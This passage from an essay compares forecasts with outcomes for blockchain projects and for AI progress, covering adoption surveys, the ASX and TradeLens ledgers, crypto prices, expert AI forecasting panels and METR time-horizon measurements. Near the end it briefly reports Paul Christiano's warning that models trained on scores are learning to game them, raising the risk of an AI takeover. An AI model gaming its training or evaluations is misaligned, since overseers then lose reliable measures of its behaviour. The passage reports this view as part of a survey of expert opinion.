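The overview also reprinted a decision chart from the US Department of Homeland Security. Vuorinen (2018), in *NIST weighs in on the blockchain*, put it into words. A blockchain may be useful if all of these are true:

- several parties need a shared, consistent store of data;
- more than one of them contributes to it;
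- nobody will ever update or delete a record;
- the data are not sensitive;
- the parties disagree about who should control the store;
- they want a tamper-proof log of everything written to it.

Otherwise the chart leads to a database, or just e-mail and spreadsheets. Two computer scientists at ETH Zurich had drawn up a similar chart. Yaga and colleagues noted that most of its paths lead to "no" and only a few to "maybe".

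Companies were staying away from blockchain. Gartner (2018) found that 1% of chief information officers had adopted it in any form, 8% were experimenting or planning to soon, and 77% had no interest or no plans to act. The survey covered 3,160 officers in 98 countries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Blockchain Adoption Abysmally Low* (2018). It is good evidence because these officers would have had to approve the projects. David Furlonger, the Gartner analyst who presented the results, called the state of adoption "massively hyped". A year later, Gartner (2019) found that 11% had adopted blockchain or would soon, and reported that most projects never got past the experimental stage. As with virtual worlds, Gartner's surveys were much more reliable than its forecasts. In the same years, it was forecasting that blockchain would add more than $3 trillion of business value by 2030.

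Charities and aid agencies had also taken up the idea. The Center for Global Development's *Blockchain and Economic Development* examined its use for cheaper international payments, proof of identity, property rights and aid. It argued that the gains might be dramatic in some cases and marginal in others, but that the main obstacles were often not technological.

In 2018 three evaluation specialists, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, searched the Internet for blockchain projects in international development and found 43. Crowdfund Insider's *USAID* (2018) quotes their examples of the projects' claims, including operating costs "reduced up to 90%". The evaluators found no documented evidence of such results, and none of the blockchain firms they contacted would share data.

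Vota (2018), in *Blockchain Use Case Failure*, reported this under the subtitle "43 Projects and Zero Impact Found", and the press repeated it as proof that blockchain had failed. Burg protested in the comments below the article that he and his colleagues "did not debunk anything" and had wanted to show how to fill gaps in knowledge when designing a project. Another reader suggested that "zero impact measured" would have been more accurate. That is fair, since nobody had shown that the projects did no good. But a firm that advertises a 90% saving has presumably calculated it, so the fact that every firm refused to show its figures counts against them.

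Vota also cited David Gerard, a critic of crypto and of Gartner's curve. Gerard had found that only one organisation was using a well-known World Food Programme blockchain, so it amounted to four copies of the same database.

Five years later the evidence was little better. Frontier Tech Hub's *Blockchain for International Development and Humanitarian Use Cases* (2023), a study funded by British aid, covered 15 pilot projects, nine of which the Hub had funded. The researchers ranked trust as the most important benefit, but they relied mainly on project documents, interviews and a survey that only six of the pilots answered. They wrote that the use of blockchain in the sector "remains poorly documented", and advised against using it unless it had clear advantages over existing systems.

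### The Australian stock exchange

The most ambitious corporate project was in Sydney. When somebody sells shares on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX), a system called CHESS works out what each broker owes, exchanges the shares for the money and records the new owner. In December 2017 ASX announced that it would replace CHESS, which dates from the 1990s, with a distributed ledger built by the American start-up Digital Asset. Brokers and banks would then share one up-to-date record instead of reconciling their own records with the exchange's.

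ASX's plan passes some of the tests on the Homeland Security chart, because many firms would use and contribute to the data. But there was no dispute over who should control the records. ASX already controlled them, supervised by Australian regulators, and would have kept control.

On 10 February 2022 ASX told investors that the project was "progressing well" and on course to start in April 2023. Le May, in *Federal Court approves $20.5 million penalty for ASX Ltd over misleading statement*, reports that staff had for months been rating it "red", meaning it had serious unresolved problems. Six weeks after the announcement, ASX said a delay was likely. In November it stopped work and wrote off between A$245 million and A$255 million (ASX, 2022). The consultancy Accenture had estimated that the software was only 63% complete. It blamed the complex interaction between ASX's requirements and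 the ledger, which made the system harder to scale up and maintain. It also found that teams at ASX and Digital Asset worked and reported separately, and so had different views of the project's progress.

In November 2023 ASX chose a conventional product from the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services. Shome's *CHESS Replacement* (2023) put the cost of the first phase at A$105 million to A$125 million. The product can also work with distributed ledgers, as ASX explained in a webinar Q&A for market participants (2023), but the exchange wanted to replace the core functions first. The clearing part went live on 20 April 2026, according to *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026), published by the Australian regulator, ASIC. Settlement and the register of owners, which the ledger was largely meant for, are still to come. The Star's *ASX admits to misleading on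 CHESS software upgrade, agrees to $14.5 million penalty* (2026) gives 2029 as the expected date of completion, more than a decade after the first announcement. ASIC had sued ASX over the "progressing well" statement, and ASX admitted in June 2026 that it was misleading.

ASX's problems have continued. The Straits Times' *Australia's ASX says 'turning point' reached after trading outages* (2026) reports three years of trading outages and settlement delays, after which ASIC ordered the exchange to hold an extra A$150 million in capital. An exchange with this record might have failed to replace CHESS with any technology. Digital Asset's software has worked elsewhere. Since 2021 the American firm Broadridge has used it to record short-term loans between financial institutions, worth about $1 trillion a month by 2023. The Australian case is therefore better evidence that a shared ledger complicates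 a large project than that the technology cannot work.

### TradeLens

In 2018, IBM and the Danish shipping company Maersk launched TradeLens, a platform for the documents that accompany shipping containers. Shippers, ports, customs offices and competing carriers would all read and add to the same record. It seemed a much better match for a blockchain than CHESS because the carriers were rivals with nobody in charge of them all, although their documents are commercially sensitive.

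The main objection to TradeLens came early, in 2018, when the chief executive of the German carrier Hapag-Lloyd said the industry needed a platform that did not belong to Maersk and IBM. Hapag-Lloyd joined the following year anyway. By mid-2019, according to ABI Research, five of the six largest carriers were using TradeLens, and those five carried more than half of the world's container volume. IBM (2021) still described TradeLens as "an open and neutral industry platform" when Hapag-Lloyd and the Japanese carrier ONE completed their connections to it.

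In November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they were closing TradeLens (Maersk, 2022). Rotem Hershko, the Maersk manager responsible, said that they had built a viable platform but that "the need for full global industry collaboration has not been achieved", and that TradeLens could not support itself as a business. *The closure of TradeLens*, an article in the Port of Barcelona's magazine PierNext, was more positive, saying that the platform had shown blockchains could solve several problems in tracking cargo.

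Both may be right, since the platform worked well enough to attract most of the big carriers. But a tamper-proof ledger protects its users against secret changes to records, and it could not help with the worry of Maersk's competitors, which was who would run the platform and profit from it. No one has shown that the blockchain tracked containers better than a database run by a neutral body would have.

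Stephen Diehl, a programmer who had worked on permissioned blockchains, wrote in *Countering the Crypto Lobby* that data protection rules often require the owners of such a blockchain to be able to change its records. Once they can, he argued, it is a database with an audit log, which companies already had in the 1970s.

### The 2022 letter and its critics

Diehl was writing to promote a letter to the leaders of Congress. In the *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy* (2022), dated 1 June, Sal Bayat, Tim Bray, Grady Booch and 23 other technologists urged politicians to be sceptical of the industry's claims and to resist its lobbyists. Gerard signed, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier. They argued that:

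- append-only ledgers had been known since 1980 and had only limited uses;
- nobody can reverse a blockchain payment, so victims of fraud have no remedy;
- public ledgers expose people's finances to everyone, while the few private ones are "a gift to money-launderers";
- after more than thirteen years the technology had few if any uses in the real economy, and would remain "forever unsuitable as a foundation for large-scale economic activity".

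They then opened the letter to other signatures. Most press accounts, including one in The Harvard Crimson, gave the total as 1,500, but Diehl, in *Congressional Letter Campaign*, counted 1,700 at the close. The total does not confirm, as he claimed, that most technologists were deeply sceptical, because people sign petitions they agree with. Electric Capital, a venture firm that invests in open-source crypto projects, counted more than 18,000 developers a month contributing to them at the end of 2021. Specialists were divided, and most of those who built blockchains had a financial interest in them.

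The industry's replies focused on reversing payments. DeCential's *Crypto Skepticism Reaches Absurd Heights in Recent Congressional Letter*, an editorial on a crypto news site, argued that irreversibility was the whole point, because anybody who could reverse payments could also block people from the network. L33tz's *In Support Of Responsibly Assessing Bitcoin And Fintech*, an opinion article for *Bitcoin Magazine*, replied that most users keep their coins with companies that can reverse transactions, and that the issuers of most dollar-backed tokens can too.

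These defences are hard to combine. If people rely on a company to correct mistakes, they are trusting a third party again, so they gain little from Bitcoin's expensive method of avoiding one. But the letter's wording was also too strong. In 2016, after a thief took about $50 million worth of coins from an investment fund on Ethereum, most of the network agreed to change the software and return the money. L33tz quoted a better objection from the cryptographer Matthew Green, who pointed out that the signers had criticised blockchains both for lacking privacy and for providing it.

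Twenty human rights activists also wrote to Congress. According to The Block's *Open letter to Congress highlights rift among technologists over blockchains*, they conceded that the industry was "undoubtedly rife with scams". But they argued that people in rich democracies had little experience of frozen bank accounts, collapsing currencies or extortionate fees for sending money home, and that Bitcoin had helped people in Cuba, Afghanistan and Venezuela. They gave no figures for how many people it had helped, but a currency can be valuable to a dissident whose account the government has frozen even if hardly anyone else uses it. The signers of the first letter, who wrote mainly about ordinary Americans, did not answer this argument.

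### Payments

Bitcoin has not become an everyday means of payment. In December 2017, when demand for space in its blocks peaked, the average transaction fee passed $50, and Steam, a large online shop for computer games, stopped accepting bitcoin. A Federal Reserve survey found that 11% of American adults held cryptocurrency as an investment in 2021, but only 2% bought anything with it.

El Salvador tried hardest to get people to use bitcoin. In September 2021 it made bitcoin legal tender and gave $30 worth to every citizen who installed the government's wallet app. DeCential's editorial cited the policy as a success that had given people hope. In a survey by the Central American University in San Salvador, about 8% of respondents said they had used bitcoin in 2024. Early in 2025 the government made acceptance voluntary again to meet a condition of a loan from the International Monetary Fund.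 The editorial's other example was *Axie Infinity*, a game whose players in the Philippines were earning a living in tokens. By the time the editorial appeared, the token they earned had lost more than 95% of its peak value.

Stablecoins, tokens that their issuers promise to keep at a fixed price, usually one dollar, have done better. The design is fragile if the issuer doesn't hold real dollars to back the token. TerraUSD relied on a trading scheme involving a sister token, Luna, and both collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion. Diehl asked that month what stablecoins offered that banks did not, apart from more risk. But the larger issuers, Tether and Circle, held reserves and survived, and the value of stablecoins in circulation grew from about $160 billion in mid-2022 to more than $300 billion in October 2025.

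In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first American federal law on stablecoins. It requires issuers to back every token with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, and to be able to freeze tokens under a court order. The law therefore provides some of the human intervention that the signers of the 2022 letter had asked for, by making users rely on a trusted company again.

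People use stablecoins to send money abroad and to hold dollars in countries with high inflation, but mostly to trade other tokens. Visa and the data firm Allium examined $2.2 trillion of stablecoin transfers in April 2024 and classed only $149 billion, or 7%, as genuine payments. That is a real payments business, but far smaller than the headline totals suggest. The same confusion between a system's total activity and its customers' use of it had helped spread the Internet traffic myth.

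### Prices

Bitcoin is the strongest evidence for the claim that sceptics most often rejected, that the tokens would keep some value. In March 2018 the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff said that Bitcoin was much more likely to be worth $100 than $100,000 ten years later. It passed $100,000 in December 2024. Its price has boomed and crashed repeatedly, whereas the curve of Gartner's hype cycle has only one peak.

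| Peak | Price | Later | Price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | $19,800 | December 2018 | $3,200 | 84% |
| November 2021 | $69,000 | November 2022 | $15,500 | 78% |
| October 2025 | $126,000 | 30 November 2026 | $59,448 | 53% |

The last price comes from Bitcoin Is Dead (2022), a website that collects announcements of Bitcoin's death and lists the letter to Congress among them. A bitcoin cost $31,452 on the day of the letter, and its price had risen 89% by November 2026. As the site acknowledges, this does not settle the criticism, and the signers had not forecast the price. Schneier, who told *The Harvard Crimson* that Bitcoin had "no practical use", also said that nobody could kill it because it was international.

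Someone who bought bitcoin at its 2017 peak had tripled their money by November 2026, while someone who bought at its 2021 peak had lost 14%.

Large institutions now hold much of the supply. In January 2024 the SEC, the American securities regulator, allowed funds that hold bitcoins to trade on stock exchanges, and by late 2025 these funds owned about 1.3 million bitcoins. A software company called Strategy, which began buying in 2020, owned another 650,000, about 3% of all the bitcoins that will ever exist. In March 2025 Trump ordered the government to keep the bitcoins it had seized from criminals as a strategic reserve. The cryptocurrency industry had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. Lobbying may have made the law friendlier to the industry, which may have attracted buyers, so the price is not independent evidence of the technology's merit.

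Most other tokens have done far worse than bitcoin. A 2023 study of more than 73,000 NFT collections found that 95% had a market value of zero. The data company CoinGecko found that more than half of the nearly seven million cryptocurrencies launched since 2021 had stopped trading by the spring of 2025.

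## Artificial intelligence: experts expect more than the public

The people who expected too much of cryptocurrency were mainly those who had bought it. By contrast, AI researchers and experienced forecasters expect more from artificial intelligence than the public does, and when their forecasts have come due, the most common error has been to expect too little.

The present boom began in November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It runs on a language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. Its makers then train it further by rewarding good answers. Unlike the expert systems of the 1980s, it does not need knowledge engineers to write its rules. By late 2026 the best models could finish many software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and AI had helped to prove one of the most famous conjectures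 in mathematics.

### What the two groups expect

In April 2025, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared the answers of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI specialists, all surveyed in the second half of 2024.

| Over the next 20 years | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the United States will be positive | 17% | 56% |
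| AI's effect on the United States will be negative | 35% | 15% |
| AI will benefit medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI is very or extremely likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| AI will harm elections | 50% | 61% |

The public expects more than the experts in some respects. More of the public than of the experts foresaw job losses and major harm, and 40% thought AI would become able to think on its own, which about half the experts called unlikely. The experts were more pessimistic about some occupations, with 62% expecting fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Most of Pew's questions are about whether an effect will be good or bad, so people who think AI will be immensely powerful and ruinous count as pessimists, as do people who think it is useless.

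The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer to measuring how much people expect. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and asks the same people for numerical forecasts at regular intervals. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the first results, the public's median forecast showed less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more progress in 21%. For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to handle 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the public.

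The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-step scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. They also forecast when AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The table shows results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

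| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact by 2040, asked in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same people, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

On average, the experts gave a 70% chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity by 2040, including 11% for level 10. Over nine months, the superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, raised their estimates twice as much as the experts did, while the public's estimates hardly changed. For the eight-hour tasks, the public's forecast date was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

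### Who answered, and what they had to gain

Pew Research Center surveyed the public through a panel that it recruits by writing to random addresses. No comparable list of AI experts exists, so Pew collected the names of people who had spoken or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and e-mailed 7,933 of them. About one in eight completed the survey. The conferences included NeurIPS, one of the main academic meetings, and trade shows where companies sell AI. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows what a representative group of AI experts would look like. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so a sample with more women would have been less hopeful.

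LEAP's 339 experts took part by invitation and included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 researchers at policy organisations. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute reweighted the public's answers to match the American population, but weighting by age or education cannot correct for an unusual interest in such surveys. This may partly explain why 42% of LEAP's public expected a positive effect from AI, against 17% in Pew's survey. If so, the gap between experts and ordinary Americans is wider than in LEAP's results.

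People who work on AI have an interest in high expectations for it. They may own shares in AI companies or depend on grants, and most chose the field because they thought it mattered. If this interest were driving LEAP's forecasts, the industry group should have had higher expectations than the economists. The institute compared the four expert groups on every suitable question and found a statistically significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would have produced about 20. This test is imperfect, since three-quarters of the industry group worked outside the five leading companies. The superforecasters are better evidence, because few of them earn their living from AI, and by spring 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did.

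One of LEAP's most quoted results was wrong as first published. Panellists had read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave the average expert's chance of rapid progress as 23%. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030, which is not the probability of that outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. That forecaster would answer 26% (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10). Another forecaster, certain that the outcome will be ambiguous and that 26% of the panel will call it rapid, would give the same answer despite holding quite different beliefs.

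Readers on an online forum pointed this out within days, and the institute reworded the finding to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Nobody can tell how many respondents had misread the question in the same way as the report. Even in the slow description, AI was doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so a respondent who expected much less had no good answer. The error affected one of the 18 questions and did not affect the eight-hour forecast or the other questions with a checkable result.

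### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including some from AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability that each group had given to the actual outcomes of the AI questions.

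| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event given an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so one such event does not prove the forecaster wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of a forecasting error, but they are not independent, because faster progress in language models caused all of them.

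Both groups of forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a formula that simply continued each trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the formula either. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either group.

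The results provide little evidence about the tournament's largest question, which was whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100. People who did well on the short-term questions were as likely as the others to expect one.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, worked with the organisers of the AI Digest survey to study a more enthusiastic group. In the survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the organisers' newsletter and social media account, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

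| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real Python programs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
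| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress at repairing programs, and they overestimated how much the public would come to worry about technology by a factor of about three. They were close on research tasks and mathematics. Their largest underestimate was of revenue, which is surprising for a group that expected so much from AI. Epoch AI calculated that the three companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected them sooner.

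LEAP's experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a coding test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a report on the survey wave of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A commenter on the report noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each. A score based on so few problems is a noisy measure, but the experts had still expected the same jump to take five years.

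### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of the seven. In August and September 2025 LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these Millennium Prize problems. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

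An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, about 14 months after the survey. The median expert had put the chance of success by then at 10% at most.

The forecasters had explained their reasoning. Those with low numbers pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that olympiad questions suit gifted teenagers with an afternoon to spare, while a Millennium problem can consume a career. Several thought that language models could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts such a problem would need. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was a very long way from saying anything serious about these problems. Those with high numbers relied on AI's results at the olympiad and on a claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving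 one of the seven. (The problem in question was a different one, about the equations of fluid flow.)

The figure for 2027 is low partly because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which several forecasters thought ruled out 2027 whatever AI could do. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least an even chance by 2030, and a quarter gave 10% or less. The median obscures this spread, and many well-informed people were not very surprised.

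A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), was stricter. It required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, so a proof that people and AI produced together might not count. The median forecast of the 17 people who had answered was December 2035. Forecasts of the same kind of event can therefore depend heavily on how the question is worded.

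### How long a task can AI do?

The most discussed measure of AI's progress comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR hires skilled programmers to carry out software tasks and records how long they take, then sets AI models the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve giving the chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a human *t* hours:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

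Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and *k* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

*t* = *h* / 4^(1/*k*)

When *k* is two-thirds, the 80% horizon is one-eighth of the 50% horizon. Someone who compares a forecast at one level with a result at the other can therefore be wrong by a factor of eight without noticing.

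METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons measure tasks by how long they take a capable person who is new to the project. Models usually finish much faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. A model with that horizon is also more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than others. GPT-5, with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

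Equal steps on METR's graph are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. The reanalysis found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

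In LEAP's April and May 2026 wave, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, progress that the experts had expected to take most of the year.

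*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which contains METR's latest figures, from 20 November, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours is a 50% horizon, so it does not directly test the panel's forecasts, which were for 80% horizons. The 80% horizon can be estimated in two ways. Early in the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, eight times the best 80% figure in April. If that ratio still holds, 27 hours at the 50% level corresponds to 3.4 hours at the 80% level, and the experts were exactly right. If the 80% horizon has instead doubled every 3.6 months since May, it was almost 12 hours by early December, and AI passed the eight-hour mark about four years before the experts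 expected. The estimates differ partly because METR changed its tasks between the earlier measurements and November's, and the true figure probably lies between them.

At the 50% level, the best comparison is with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in light of Opus 4.6 and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much nearer to the January forecast. The March guess may still prove right, since the year was not over and the new tasks are harder than the old ones, but specialists whose forecasts have often been too low can also overcorrect.

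The uncertainty is large for all recent models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* noted that METR's public table had not changed between 8 May and 6 October, so people quoting it were using old numbers for five months while models improved quickly.

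### From tests to ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the answer. Models learn such work fastest because their makers can train them on millions of attempts and reward those that pass. METR's November update therefore also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

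Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks that Epoch's staff had done and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of test results, but they scored 17 points apart on this work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

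Ramez Naam, an investor and science fiction writer, thinks the most influential forecasts rest on the wrong measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how long a task AI could complete in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap arises because a company's staff know their own projects and need less time for a task than METR's newcomers would, so the same work counts as a shorter task. That can hardly account for a factor of 33, and Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October. The criticism applies less to METR, which has long said that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, than to people who extend its graph to predict when AI will do a month's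 work.

Inside the AI companies, however, AI does seem to be speeding up research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data that Anthropic shared, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. Outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust, but METR was free to tell them so, whereas UUNet's rivals and customers had no such disclosure in the 1990s.

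Experts do not assume that powerful AI will quickly make the economy richer. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median person in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, close to the average of recent decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one of LEAP's forecasters compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Self-driving cars may be ready, but a company still has to launch them city by city and satisfy each regulator.

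### The specialists who disagree

The expert forecasts in this section are medians, and some of the best-known specialists expect much more or much less. *Introducing LEAP* collects predictions by the heads of AI companies. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, would probably arrive before President Trump's term ended. Hassabis estimated that it would take five to ten years. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but it had not done so by then.

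The LEAP panel expected AGI much later. Under its demanding definition, AI had to outperform the top tenth of professionals at almost all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so expected it around 2050. The superforecasters said 2047. The panel answered in spring 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

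Company heads see unreleased models, which gives them real information, but they also raise money from people who believe them. Some of the most alarming forecasts come from people with less to sell. *Forbes Australia* reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His reasoning is that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. He gave no probability in that statement, so nobody will be able to check it as precisely as the olympiad forecasts.

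Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has long argued that AI will take much longer to transform the economy than most of his colleagues expect. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published that November, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Epoch AI notes that Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the much faster scenario *AI 2027*, disagree less about how quickly test scores will rise than about what the scores mean. New benchmark records therefore do little to settle their disagreement, and evidence about work that nobody can grade automatically would help more.

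*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for slow change. It distinguishes between better AI methods, products that use the methods, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each step takes longer than the one before. Factories needed several decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take similarly long, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They count electricity and the Internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed METR's move to more open-ended tasks and that the models' poor results on them did not surprise him.

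Their argument is compatible with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because it is mainly about adoption rather than capability. Revenue growth is harder to reconcile with it, since companies and consumers were spending nearly five times as much on AI at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. But even if all the customers had been American, $30 billion would be only about a thousandth of America's annual output, and rapid growth from such a small base is compatible with slow change in the economy as a whole.

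### Share prices

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, the index that crashed in 2000, dropped 5.5% on 5 November and ended the day about 12% below its October record. It was slightly lower still on 4 December. According to 24/7 Wall St., the leading index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value in October and November. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies were financing their data centres, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

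Comparisons with 2000 were common, and *The Wall Street Journal* published one in November. Price movements alone still bore little resemblance to those of 2000, when the Nasdaq lost about a third of its value within five weeks of its peak.

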